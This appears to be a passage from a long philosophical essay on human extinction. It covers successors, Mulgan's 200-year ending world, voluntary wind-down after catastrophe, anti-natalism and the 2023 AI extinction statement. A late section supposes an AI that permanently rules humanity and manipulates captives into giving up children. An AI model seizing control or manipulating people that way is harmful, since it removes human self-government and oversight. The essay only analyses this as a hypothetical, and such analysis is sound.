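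On the equivalence view, there is nothing to regret about the peaceful replacement in 2200. On the further-loss view, little or nothing is lost if what matters is future happiness, but everything is lost if what matters is the continued existence of humans.

In a critical reply published in 2026, the philosopher Murilo Vilaça objects that Torres doesn't review enough of the literature to support the claims that bioethicists have neglected the subject and that philosophers lack a good framework for it. He searched for work on superintelligence that mentions a theoretical framework and found 259 results, or 174 when he added the word "ethics". He also worries that superintelligence is a "charismatic" threat, so vivid that it distracts people from dangers for which there is better evidence.

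Neither point weakens Torres's analysis much. The search results show that people have written about superintelligence, but not that they have answered Torres's question, and Vilaça acknowledges that some of the results may be irrelevant. Torres also doubts that superintelligence will kill everyone, and uses the scenario only as a hypothetical case. Vilaça's worry about charismatic threats is more relevant to deciding how much money to spend on preventing such a threat.

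Vilaça has a stronger complaint about the label "digital eugenics", which Torres had associated with a paper Vilaça wrote with Andrea Lavazza. He replies that the paper doesn't recommend replacing humanity. It considers a case in which extinction is imminent and nobody can prevent it, and argues that creating successors who preserve some of what is valuable about humans would be better than doing nothing. Building successors in that case would not deprive humanity of a future, so a person could support it and still oppose replacement while humans have a chance of surviving.

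## People who know that humanity will end in 200 years

Lavazza and Vilaça imagined people building successors because nobody could prevent humanity's extinction. Those people would also have to decide how to live in the time they had left. In *Philosophy for an ending world*, a book of imaginary lectures and debates, the philosopher Tim Mulgan imagines people with 200 years left. Everyone knows that the end is coming and that nothing can stop it, but no adult can expect to live to see it. If parents are about 30 when their children are born, there is time for six or seven more generations.

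In the abstract for a talk at the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2024), Mulgan asks how knowing that humanity will end in 200 years would affect our thinking about the meaning of life, the existence of God, having children, and making up for historical injustice. He considers a world where people know this a credible possible future as well as a useful thought experiment.

### Why people might need successors

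Mulgan's case follows two by Samuel Scheffler. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks most people would be horrified, partly because the asteroid would kill the people they love. He thinks few would shrug it off just because they wouldn't be there to see it, and few would decide whether to welcome it by weighing the joy it would end against the suffering.

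To remove that reason for horror, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can expect a normal lifespan, yet most people sink into apathy. Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but he conjectures that people in this position would lose confidence in the value of many of the things they do. Cancer researchers, for example, work on cures they don't expect to live to see, but they would have much less reason to continue if there were soon to be no patients. A new species of nonhuman persons might console us a little, but Scheffler doubts that it would seem as good to us as the survival of our own.

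Everyone now alive will die before very long, yet governments don't treat this as a crisis. The infertile world differs only in that nobody new will be born. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the birth of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

The despair might have other causes. The last people would have nobody to look after them in old age, but Scheffler thinks they would still despair if robots could do it. Shock at the news might also explain the despair. Scheffler doubts this too, and expects that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

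Scheffler distinguishes between people losing confidence in the value of their activities and those activities actually losing their value. The first doesn't prove the second, but he thinks most of us tacitly accept that both would happen. If a drug could make people in the infertile world falsely believe that humanity would continue, they wouldn't think taking it was as good as having real successors. He finds it implausible that cancer research would keep its value if humanity had no future, but is less sure about scholarship. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably still matter a great deal.

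With 200 years left, much more would be worth doing than in either of Scheffler's cases. A cancer cure that took 50 years to find would help patients for another 150. A plan to store nuclear waste safely for 10,000 years would be mostly unnecessary, because there would be no one left to protect after the first 200.

### Whether every generation has the same problem

Humanity will end eventually anyway. In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler replies that we don't need humanity to be immortal, only to survive for a long and indefinite period after our deaths. He isn't sure we have a reason for this distinction. He suspects we don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters.

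In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston argues that not just any future would reassure us. If our descendants were going to be docile food for aliens, we might be as demoralised as if we were going to have none. We seem to need successors whose own lives have value. But the last people will have no successors, so on this view their lives can't have value. The generation before them then has no successors of the right kind, so its lives can't have value either, and the same reasoning applies to every generation back to the first humans. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Since the conclusion is absurd, he rejects the idea that the value of our lives depends on successors in this way.

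His argument works only if the dependence is complete. Suppose a fraction d of the value of people's lives depends on how good the next generation's lives are, and the rest doesn't. If a life with everything it needs is worth 1, then

value of a life = (1 − d) + d × value of a life in the next generation

The last generation's lives are worth 1 − d, those of the generation before are worth 1 − d², and those of the kth generation from the end are worth 1 − d^k.

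| Share of value that depends on successors | Last generation | Second from the end | Third from the end | Seventh from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 27% | 52% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alvy is right only in the bottom row. Scheffler's exceptions for pain relief and friendship put him in one of the other rows, so he can escape Johnston's argument, but he would have to soften his boldest claim, that the very idea of things mattering is insecure unless humanity has a future. If half the value of a life depends on successors, people who learn that seven generations remain lose about 1% of their lives' value, and most of the harm falls on the last two or three generations.

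### Pleasures that need no future

Johnston thinks much of what is valuable in life does not depend on anyone living after us, such as enjoying food, conversation, music and sex, or helping a neighbour in distress, which does good straight away. He expects even the last people could be thankful for what human lives have contained, although horror at the approaching end would lessen their gratitude.

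In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman describes Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much as before, so Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to value it less. Scheffler could answer that Alice also saw herself as carrying on a tradition of sculpture, which is now ending. Timmerman accepts that reasonable people disagree about this. But if Alice's work has lost some of its value, it has surely kept most of it.

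Timmerman also thinks that most people work mainly on projects meant to help or please people already alive, and that the rest could switch to such projects. He imagines a family who study art for years before a trip to Paris, only for the Louvre to burn down the night before their visit. They go cycling and sightseeing instead and have a better holiday than they would have had at the museum, but they are still right to be sorry about the Louvre. Similarly, people who learned that humanity was ending might have lives as good as they had expected and still have reason to grieve.

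That reason is partly impartial, because the world will contain much less good than they had expected, and partly personal. Someone who chose a career, a home and a partner with children in mind has lost something central to who she is, even if she later finds other things to live for.

The personal reason would weaken over time in Mulgan's world. A woman born in the hundredth year would never have expected humanity to continue for long, so she would have no plans that depended on it to give up. Scheffler would expect her to lack confidence from the start in what she does, but on Timmerman's account she could build her life around other things. It is hard to say who is right because, as Johnston points out, people may not react in such cases the way they think they would.

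### When the end comes

Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity dies out. Some generation has to be the last, and its projects will come to a premature end whether that happens in 200 years or 200,000. The model above illustrates this. If half the value of a life depends on successors, the generations together lose almost exactly one generation's worth of value, whether there are seven of them or 7,000. Delaying extinction changes who bears this loss without reducing it.

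The people near the end still have strong reasons to want a delay. According to Handfield, Lenman compares them to people who had planned to have children and discover that they can't. Handfield adds that all the reasons based on what is good for particular people favour delay. If the people of the two-hundredth year could put off the end by a century, their own projects would benefit. A later generation would then be the last, but its members would not otherwise have existed, so the delay would not have made them worse off. He also suggests that extinction harms people less the earlier they lived. For example, if everyone gave up philosophy soon after Handfield's death, this would threaten his work much more than Plato's.

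Lenman thinks that the desire for successors is reasonable but that other considerations can outweigh it. It would be wrong, for example, to bring many people into the world knowing that they would suffer.

Lenman's impersonal claim is convincing about the misfortune of being last, but someone who holds the total view also counts the good lives that a delay makes possible. If 8 billion people lived happily for another century before the end, that would be an enormous gain, even though somebody would still be last. Lenman can deny this only if he also assumes that adding happy people doesn't make the world better.

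Timing could also matter because humanity might leave important business unfinished. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested that dying out soon would be unfortunate for this reason, and *Unfinished Business* develops the idea as an alternative to counting welfare. Suppose a government has promised to return stolen land over the next 250 years. In Mulgan's world, the last claimants would never get their land, so the government should speed up the programme. Bennett's reason to delay the end would disappear once all such work was complete, whereas on the total view more time would be better for as long as people's lives were good.

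### Pessimism and the last children

A chapter with the same title as *Philosophy for an ending world* discusses philosophical pessimism and the ethics of having children. In it, Mulgan says the aim is to get people to explore the ending world, without defending any particular conclusions about it.

Some optimists hope that a long and happy future will make up for the wars, famines and diseases of the past, but the deadline leaves only two centuries for that to happen. Johnston doesn't need that hope, because he thinks human life has already been a kind of natural miracle, whatever comes next. Benatar gains no new argument from the deadline, because his objection to bringing people into existence doesn't depend on how long humanity will last.

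For people who think having children is usually permissible, the date of birth would start to matter. Suppose the end will be sudden and people otherwise live to 80. A child born by the 120th year can have a full life, but one born in the 150th will die at 50, and one born in the 190th at 10.

Parents could avoid all these early deaths by having no children after the 120th year. But everyone alive at the end would be at least 80, and for years beforehand hardly anyone would be strong enough to grow food or nurse the sick. People would also have created Scheffler's infertile world 80 years before they had to. A child born in the 150th year might have 50 good years and make many other people's lives better, and most people would probably think such a life worth starting. Having a child in the 190th year would be much harder to justify, especially if the parents mainly wanted company at the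 end. So births might fall gradually, though it would be hard to decide who should have the last children.

### Preparing people to live well at the end

A central question of *Philosophy for an ending world* is whether we could equip our descendants to flourish in such a world even if we can't imagine flourishing there ourselves. Mulgan argues that we owe it to future people to start multigenerational projects to change our inherited traditions and values so that they still make sense at humanity's end.

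A university might teach its students to admire discoveries above everything else. In the early decades this does no harm, because new discoveries will be useful for more than a century. By the 190th year, hardly anyone can make a discovery that others will build on. Students would then be better off if earlier generations of teachers had gradually put more weight on the pleasure of understanding what people already know. In the model, such changes reduce the share of a life's value that depends on successors. If that share falls from 90% to 50%, lives in the last generation are worth 50% of their full value instead of 10%.

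This work would also help the people who began it. Like cancer research, it needs successors, so it would give early generations a project that could occupy people for most of the 200 years. Unlike Scheffler's drug, it wouldn't require false beliefs.

Mulgan's sources include *Radical Hope*, Jonathan Lear's book about how the Crow people faced the loss of the way of life that had given their actions meaning. The Crow could hope that their children would find new ways to live well, even without yet knowing what those would be. The last generation in Mulgan's world can't pass that hope on to anyone, so its members would need values they could fully realise in their own lifetimes.

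Mulgan had already imagined how a change in circumstances might change people's values in his 2011 book *Ethics for a Broken World*, which Nathanson reviews under the same title. The book takes the form of lectures given after climate change has ruined the Earth. Water and farmland are so scarce that people hold a "survival lottery" to decide who will die. Three students in the book rework John Rawls's theory of justice to fit this practice, which they consider reasonable and moral. Nathanson says one of Mulgan's main aims is to show how much our moral and political ideals depend on circumstances.

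The lottery makes it easier to believe that values could change enough for people to live well at the end. But people who can get used to a lottery like that can get used to almost anything, so a last generation might be content only because it had stopped caring about things worth caring about. Mulgan's proposal is safer if people mostly shift their attention towards things they already have good reason to value, such as friendship, music and looking after the sick.

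The forecast might also be wrong. People who had learned to do without successors might not look very hard for a way to survive. A sensible society would keep some scientists checking the forecast until the end, which would burden everyone else very little.

### A condition of other values

Johnston objects to using Scheffler's conjecture to argue that survival should come before everything else. Even if other things matter only because humanity will continue, its continuation may not matter most. Johnston's comparison is with the Big Bang: nothing would matter without it either, but nobody thinks that it matters more than their children.

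Scheffler had already replied to a similar objection about oxygen. Oxygen only makes us able to value things, he said, whereas we care about humanity's survival for its own sake and would see its end as a reason for other things to matter less. This is a good answer to the comparison with the Big Bang, but it doesn't show that survival matters more than the things that depend on it. Johnston imagines that everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can save them, but a doomsday device will then wipe out humanity after they have all died natural deaths. Someone could save them and still agree with Scheffler that life would be bleaker for everyone afterwards.

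The need for successors also justifies concern only for the fairly near future. The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt point out that this need gives each of us a self-regarding reason to hope that humanity will go on. Johnston adds that a few more generations might be enough to satisfy it. In the model, if half the value of a life depends on successors, going from seven remaining generations to eight makes the lives of people now alive only 0.4 percentage points better. The difference between a thousand more years and a billion is too small to notice. Scheffler's argument therefore gives us a strong reason to prevent extinction in the near future, but not a reason to treat the loss as astronomical, as Bostrom does.

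Someone who thinks survival is the supreme value can accept all this, since the absolute rule leaves people free to pursue other aims when nobody can prevent extinction. But she can't defend the rule by saying that nothing else would matter without a future, because a patient in Mulgan's last generation would still need relief from pain.

Her rule would apply again if people could postpone the end. Suppose engineers found in the tenth year that humanity could last 220 years instead of 200, but only if everyone from then on spent all their waking hours building and repairing shelters. Her rule would require everyone to do it. People who want humanity to continue mainly so that there can be friendship, music and discovery would have good reason to refuse, because they would give up 190 years of these things to gain 20 more years without them.

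## Survivors of a ruined world who consider having no successors

In Mulgan's ending world, nobody can prevent the end. Suppose instead that a war has left 10,000 people alive in a few settlements on poisoned land. They could go on having children, but harvests are poor, most children are ill for much of their lives, and people expect this to continue for centuries. Some survivors propose a wind-down, in which nobody has more children and everyone lives out their life with as much comfort and company as the others can provide.

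A wind-down concerns only whether to start new lives. Nobody kills anyone, or forces, tricks or pressures anyone into being childless, and people who want children remain free to have them. It also differs from an individual's despair, because people can support it while valuing their own lives and looking after everyone else's. A woman who lost her family in the war may feel that her life is not worth living, but she may feel differently in a year, and she needs help from the people around her.

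Research on disasters rarely questions whether human affairs should go on. According to *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, very little of the literature on life after a catastrophe considers anything beyond the probability of eventual "recovery", and writers seldom define the word. The essay defines it as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. People could recover in this sense and still be miserable. The essay also measures how bad disasters are in "units of extinction" and allows values greater than one, so a disaster with survivors could be worse than extinction.

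### What the living gain from successors

In *A good exit*, Handfield divides humanity into n generations that do not overlap. The wellbeing of generation i is

w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

The private goods, p_i, are those a generation produces and enjoys itself, such as food, health and company. The shared goods, s_i(n), come from later generations carrying on what that generation started, so they depend on how many generations there are. Both can be negative. Constant pain would make private goods negative, and Handfield suggests that our lives might go worse if our descendants destroyed great works of art or committed terrible injustices.

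Suppose the survivors' private goods are worth 1, and a next generation would add 2 to the survivors' score by keeping up their language and finishing their archive. The next generation's private goods would be worth −8. Having children would then raise the survivors' score from 1 to 3, but the children would score −8. The children would have the same reason to have children of their own, which would raise their score to −6 but create another generation at −8.

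Handfield relies on two premises to judge such a choice impartially. Better-with holds that if everyone in a population is above a sufficiently high level of wellbeing, it is better that the population exists. Better-without holds that if everyone is below a sufficiently low level, it is better that it does not. Neither premise covers lives in between. Handfield thinks theories less favourable to adding people deserve more credence than they usually get, but he sets them aside because he wants to persuade readers who initially favour a long future.

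In the example, the survivors would benefit from having children, but according to Better-without, the world would be worse if they did. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict. He leaves open whether being created would harm the children. If it would, the survivors would be harming innocent people for their own benefit, and he suggests that having children might then be wrong.

The opposite conflict is also possible. The next generation might live happily but destroy everything the survivors cared about. The survivors would then prefer to have no successors, even though the world would be better with them. Handfield thinks this is less likely, because people so hostile to our values would hardly be our cultural descendants.

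Handfield sees little reason to prolong the species apart from what doing so does for people. He compares two possible histories with the same number of equally good lives. In one, a population the size of New York's lasts for a short time, and in the other, a population the size of Swindon's lasts much longer. He sees no reason to prefer the longer history. He also doesn't think that preserving the contents of the Uffizi Gallery for a while after humanity had gone would be worth one person's painful kick in the shins. He accepts that Cohen's reason for conserving valuable things may apply to humanity, but thinks that enough misery would outweigh it.

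The tragic conflict arises only if all later generations would probably be wretched. Handfield expects this to become true eventually, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable and the universe will run out of usable energy. But he concedes that it would not yet be true after a nuclear war or a climate disaster. Even in the worst cases, humanity would have a non-trivial chance of outlasting the hardship, and later generations might flourish. Better-without does not rule out a future that is wretched at first and good later.

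### Whether a recovery could make up for the misery

Suppose that ten generations after the war would score −6 each. There is then a probability q that humanity recovers and has a hundred generations at +10, and otherwise it dies out. If we add up the scores, and ignore the slightly lower score of the last generation if nobody follows it, having successors is better than a wind-down when

10 × (−6) + q × 100 × 10 > 0, or q > 6%

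This sum goes beyond Handfield's model. He warns against assuming that a generation's wellbeing equals its contribution to the value of the world, and his premises don't determine how much later happiness, if any, would make up for earlier misery.

The table shows how likely recovery would have to be if the wretched and good periods had different lengths.

| Wretched generations | 10 good generations | 100 good generations | 1,000 good generations |
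|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 20 | Never enough | 12% | 1.2% |
| 50 | Never enough | 30% | 3% |

If humanity recovered but then faced Thorstad's 20% risk of extinction per century, it could expect about four more centuries, or 13 generations. The chance of recovery would then have to be about 45%.

The calculation also assumes that every generation is the same size. If recovery brought the population back to 8 billion, each good generation would contain 800,000 times as many people as the settlements do now. On the total view, a one in 13 million chance of recovery would then be enough to justify continuing. People who hold that view will therefore hardly ever support a wind-down, and anyone who does probably rejects part of the calculation.

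Many philosophers deny that later happiness can make up for earlier misery. Knutsson translates a Swedish passage according to which it matters little whether ten or a hundred perfectly happy generations come after us, but a good deal whether ten or a hundred unhappy ones do. He also praises the philosopher Clark Wolf's theory, which ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and uses other factors only to break ties. On Wolf's theory, the wind-down is better at any value of q, unless it would cause even more misery among the last people.

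A less extreme view gives suffering extra weight. If misery counts ten times as much as happiness, the chance of recovery has to be above 60%. If it counts more than about 17 times as much, even certain recovery is not enough.

A defender of the sum could point to families who settled harsh land so that their grandchildren would prosper. But most of those settlers' children presumably had hard lives that were still worth living. In the example, ten generations have lives that it would have been better not to start, and none of them agreed to the sacrifice.

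### Pessimism about any human future

In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Roger Crisp asks us to imagine choosing between not existing and an hour of torture by electric shock followed by as much happiness as we like. He thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of happiness could make up for the hour. If that belief is right, a long future that contained such torture could be worse than no future, however happy most of it was.

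Crisp's paper *Pessimism about the Future* answers two objections. The first is that a series of hours, each only slightly worse than the one before, links an hour of pain from a hangnail to an hour of torture, so it seems odd that happiness could outweigh one hour and not the next. Crisp replies that we can know that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing exactly how many hairs make the difference. The second is that a person might accept 3,600 separate seconds of torture, spread over a very long and happy life, even though they add up to an hour. Crisp replies that this may underestimate how bad the seconds are in total, and that much of the horror of torture lies in dreading the next few minutes.

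He claims only that pessimism is as reasonable as optimism. He accepts that equally good arguments might exist for the view that some experience is so wonderful that no suffering could outweigh it, though he finds this less plausible. He also points out that most people have never been tortured, and even those who have suffered agony may be unable to remember how bad it was.

Crisp's argument gives the survivors no special reason to stop, because it applied just as well before the war. He also compares a future with one in which all sentient life has ended, whereas a wind-down would end only human life, and animals would go on suffering. Woolfe (2025), in *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to Continue the Human Race?*, notes that some opponents of having children think people might need to stay around for a time to reduce the suffering of other animals.

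Benatar argues for a more general anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it. But he says in Farsight's *The Case for Anti-Natalism* that the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. He concludes that coming into existence is always a net harm, even for someone whose only misfortune is a pinprick. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts this asymmetry but denies that Benatar's conclusion follows from it.

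Woolfe quotes Benatar's comparison of procreation to a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation has children partly to escape being the last and so passes the problem on. The survivors' children in Handfield's model are in this position. Benatar would reject the 6% calculation entirely, because he thinks even a guaranteed utopia would not justify sacrificing the generations before it.

Matti Häyry and Amanda Sukenick, also anti-natalists, argue that any family line will eventually include someone with a truly miserable life. If each child had an independent 1% chance of such a life, a line with one child per generation would have a 63% chance of producing at least one miserable life within a hundred generations. Parents could prevent this by teaching their children not to have children. But Häyry and Sukenick say in *The Philosophy to End All Philosophy* (2024) that these parents would be denying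 their children the purpose they themselves had found in parenthood. Most parents would answer that the other people in the line count too.

The survivors do not need such a general theory. A woman can support having no successors because her grandchildren would be hungry and ill all their lives, and still be glad that her parents had her in better times. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes an anti-natalist position that would require people to choose extinction even if their descendants would have been happy and made nobody else worse off.

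Woolfe considers a milder view, that continuing the human race is like donating an organ to a stranger, which is good to do but not a duty. On this view, it would be permissible for the survivors to stop having children even if they expected those children to have good lives.

People could also give human survival less weight without trying to end it. In *Permissible moderate paths to human extinction*, Knutsson (2022) asks what people may do if they think extinction would be less bad than continued existence. He considers only ordinary acts, such as publishing a book, advising a government, or arguing that money for space settlement should go towards preventing violence, and sets aside killing and forced sterilisation. He argues that these ordinary acts are generally permissible and finds no reason why they would be wrong for people with this view.

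In the settlements, such a person might argue for using scarce fuel to treat the sick rather than to build a shelter for later generations. Her neighbours could agree without sharing her opinion of extinction. Knutsson's argument is convincing for open debate like this but weaker for public officials, since people who appoint someone to protect them would want to know if she cares less about humanity's survival than they do. Knutsson says people with her view have no need for secrecy, but an official might still be tempted to keep quiet.

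### Waiting to find out

Nobody can tell the survivors q, the chance of a good recovery. *Population After a Catastrophe* cites Luisa Rodriguez's argument that even if a disaster killed more than 90% of people, at least one viable group of survivors would probably last through the following decades. But survivors can last for decades without recovering. *Irrecoverable collapse* draws on work by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, and by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, to argue that populations do not automatically grow fast, so we should not assume that humanity would rebound. One careful survivor might put q at 3% and another at 60%, and they would reach opposite conclusions.

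Waiting could help because a completed wind-down can't be undone. Suppose the chance of recovery is 3%, and that people would find out for certain after one more generation whether recovery was coming. If they have to decide now, the expected score from continuing is −60 + 0.03 × 1,000, or −30, so a wind-down is better. If they can wait one generation and stop unless the news is good, the expected score is

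−6 + 0.03 × (−54 + 1,000) ≈ +22

Waiting is better as long as the chance of recovery is above about 0.6%, a tenth of the original threshold.

This depends on people learning something. If they don't, each generation can make the same argument for having one more, and all ten wretched generations might be born while people wait to find out more. The survivors could guard against this by agreeing in advance on what would change their minds, such as whether crops grow normally on test plots within 30 years.

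The survivors would not have to commit fully at the start, because people who stop having children can change their minds for two or three decades, until the youngest of them are too old to conceive. An early pause in births would leave time to study the soil, though a long one would make recovery harder.

Waiting is also harder to justify for people who think later happiness can't make up for earlier misery. In their view, nothing discovered about the future could make up for the next generation's suffering.

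### Who may decide

A council could not impose a wind-down by majority vote, because a wind-down is voluntary. Häyry likewise concludes in *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* that his argument supports only voluntary extinction for humankind. Humanize's *Bioethicist Pushes Human Extinction in Prestigious Journal* (2024), a critical article, quotes him as not wanting to impose his will on "a self-conscious collective that wants to live". Benatar denies that people have a moral right to have children, but he would keep the legal right because enforcing a ban would do great harm.

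Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 survivors choose to have no children and 100 disagree. If each couple among the 100 raises three children who go on to have families of the same size, the population will be above 10,000 again after twelve generations. The majority would have avoided creating wretched lives themselves, but humanity would continue. The dissenters' children would also grow up with fewer farmers, doctors and teachers, which could make their lives worse than if the majority had had children too.

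A complete wind-down would therefore need almost everyone's agreement. Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction* puts the probability that most people worldwide will voluntarily stop having children at approximately zero. People in a ruined world might be more willing, but those in one settlement still couldn't decide for people on another continent. They might not know that the others existed or had clean soil.

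The freedom to have children includes the freedom not to have them. Someone who holds the absolute rule would have to oppose the survivors' decision to have no successors, however wretched later generations would be. She would also have to favour forcing people to become parents if too few volunteered and doing so made extinction even slightly less likely. This is a strong reason to reject the absolute rule, and even people who value humanity highly can do so.

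A couple thinking about having a child can ask how the child would live, who would help raise it, and whether they want to be parents, without having to decide the future of humanity.

### Obligations to the dead and care for the last people

Suppose a hundred people died in the war while saving a store of seeds for later generations. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to cause extinction would wrong these people, because it would make their sacrifice less worthwhile. They compare this to a case in which Michael gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies within four months.

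In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns objects that Kaczmarek and Beard's argument relies on an unsupported assumption about the benefits of being created. She also denies that people who waste a gift betray the giver's trust when they never agreed how to use it. In her example, someone gives the neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund for their children, but they spend it on a new kitchen. Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust, but may be justified if giving up the kitchen would be too much to ask. They add that nobody can oblige another person to accept a greater sacrifice than the one they made themselves.

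The people who saved the seeds gave up their lives, so this limit would still let them ask a great deal of the survivors. But children not yet born would bear most of the hardship of continuing. The dead presumably also wanted later generations to flourish, and ten wretched generations followed by extinction would hardly make their sacrifice more worthwhile. What the survivors owe the dead is a good reason to continue if the chance of recovery is 50%, but a weak one if it is 1%.

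The survivors also owe something to whoever would be last. Benatar acknowledges that the final people would suffer a great deal unless the end came quickly. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) objects that he treats them as a single group and ignores how unequally they would share the burdens. A settlement with stores of medicine might manage fairly well, while people in a poorer one might still be digging wells at 80.

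If births stopped at once, everyone would be over 60 in 60 years, leaving no younger adults. The survivors could reduce this problem by letting the population shrink slowly. If they had 5,000 children and each later generation was half the size of the last, there would be one younger adult for every two people in their parents' generation. The 13th generation, roughly 400 years later, would have about one person. About 10,000 people would be born in that time, as many as in one more full-sized generation.

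If those people's lives were as bad as the others', this gradual wind-down would score −6 instead of 0, and continuing would be better at any chance of recovery above 5.4%. People would also have some of these children mainly as carers for their elders, which Benatar objects to. Any schedule would leave a few people alone at the end, though the survivors could reduce their isolation by bringing the last settlements together.

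### Captivity under an AI

Poisoned soil may recover, but an AI that ruled people permanently might prevent any recovery. If such an AI could stop every rebellion and keep its goals from changing, Handfield's conflict might arise billions of years before the Sun dies.

Losing control to an AI would create a serious case for having no successors only if the AI also kept people in misery. In the 2040 takeover, people's private goods could still be high, and Better-with would then imply that it is better for later generations to exist. Some shared goods would disappear, because nobody could carry on projects such as self-government. The living would therefore have less to gain from successors, but their children would not necessarily have bad lives.

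Even then, people would have to be very sure that they could never escape. Suppose each captive generation scores −6 and has a fixed chance h of being the last one in captivity, after which a hundred free generations score +10 each. The expected number of captive generations is 1/h, so the expected total is

1,000 − 6/h

which is positive as long as h is above 0.6%. At exactly 0.6%, people could expect about 5,000 years of captivity. Since the odds never change, every new generation would face the same choice. It is hard to see how prisoners could tell a 0.3% chance of freedom from a 1% chance. For people who don't let later happiness pay for earlier misery, these odds would matter much less.

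The captives might also be unable to choose freely. An AI that found people inconvenient could persuade them that having no children was noble, and their agreement would then be worth little. If it wanted to keep humans, it might create more of them itself, and then refusing to have children would not spare anyone.

### When a wind-down would be a serious option

For anyone who thinks that ordinary human lives are usually worth starting, a wind-down would be a serious option only under the following conditions:

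- Every later generation that people could foresee would have wretched lives, rather than lives that were merely poor or unfree.
- People had tried to make those lives better and failed. Handfield agrees that the reasons for ending the species sooner apply only when no such improvement is possible.
- Evidence gathered over decades, in separate communities, showed that a good recovery was either impossible or too unlikely to justify the misery before it.
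- Everyone able to have children knew about this evidence and freely chose not to have any, and those who chose otherwise could still count on help.
- The survivors had a workable plan for looking after the last people.

None of these conditions holds today. Benatar would say that the first does, because he thinks no life is worth starting. He acknowledges that most people consider their own lives good on balance, but he attributes this to optimism and selective memory. Those biases may lead people to exaggerate how good their lives are, but that does not show that nearly everyone's life is wretched.

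Having no successors would seem most attractive in the first few winters after a disaster, when people would be grieving and hungry and would know least about how the land would recover or how anyone would live two centuries later. They could therefore decide to stop when it would be better to continue. Handfield worries that the living, who gain from having successors, may instead fail to notice when it would be better to stop, and he thinks recognising this could take "great moral courage". The survivors could reduce both risks by having people in different settlements collect the evidence and by reviewing it again in each generation.

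The assumption that human affairs must go on therefore doesn't hold in every possible case, but it is a reasonable default after any war or climate disaster we can now foresee. A recovery committee would have good reason to restore farmland, clinics and schools, since these would help people already alive and improve the chances of any children they had. It would have much less reason to set a target for births, because it couldn't promise those children decent lives and would have no right to demand that anyone become a parent.

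## The 2023 public statement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority

The last case is a real proposal. On 30 May 2023, Dan Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

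Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day it came out. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledges that no leaders from Meta had signed. Some signatories worked on pandemics, climate change or nuclear weapons, and would have been very unlikely to sign a demand that AI come before everything else.

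The word "alongside" makes this much weaker than an overriding priority. All four foundation directors could sign it, including the one who treats preventing extinction as one aim among several. The Center wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the worst risks and to show them how many experts shared it. Signing is good evidence that a person took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how they would rank it against other dangers. In the press release, Hendrycks called for as much effort as the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. The release also describes addressing the harms AI is already causing as crucial.

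The statement gives no reason for making AI extinction risk a priority, so governments that want to act on it have to supply one. Most voters would not accept a budget justified by 10^16 future lives.

### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue for preventing catastrophes using the method the US government already applies to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They put the chance of one at about 17% over the next century and 1.85% over the next decade, based on Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

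They propose a set of measures that includes better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. At least five in nine people would die in a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. US agencies value preventing one death at $7 million or more. With the benefit discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the measures are worth

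0.055% × 330 million × $7 million ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

About $517 billion of this would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are 20 times the cost.

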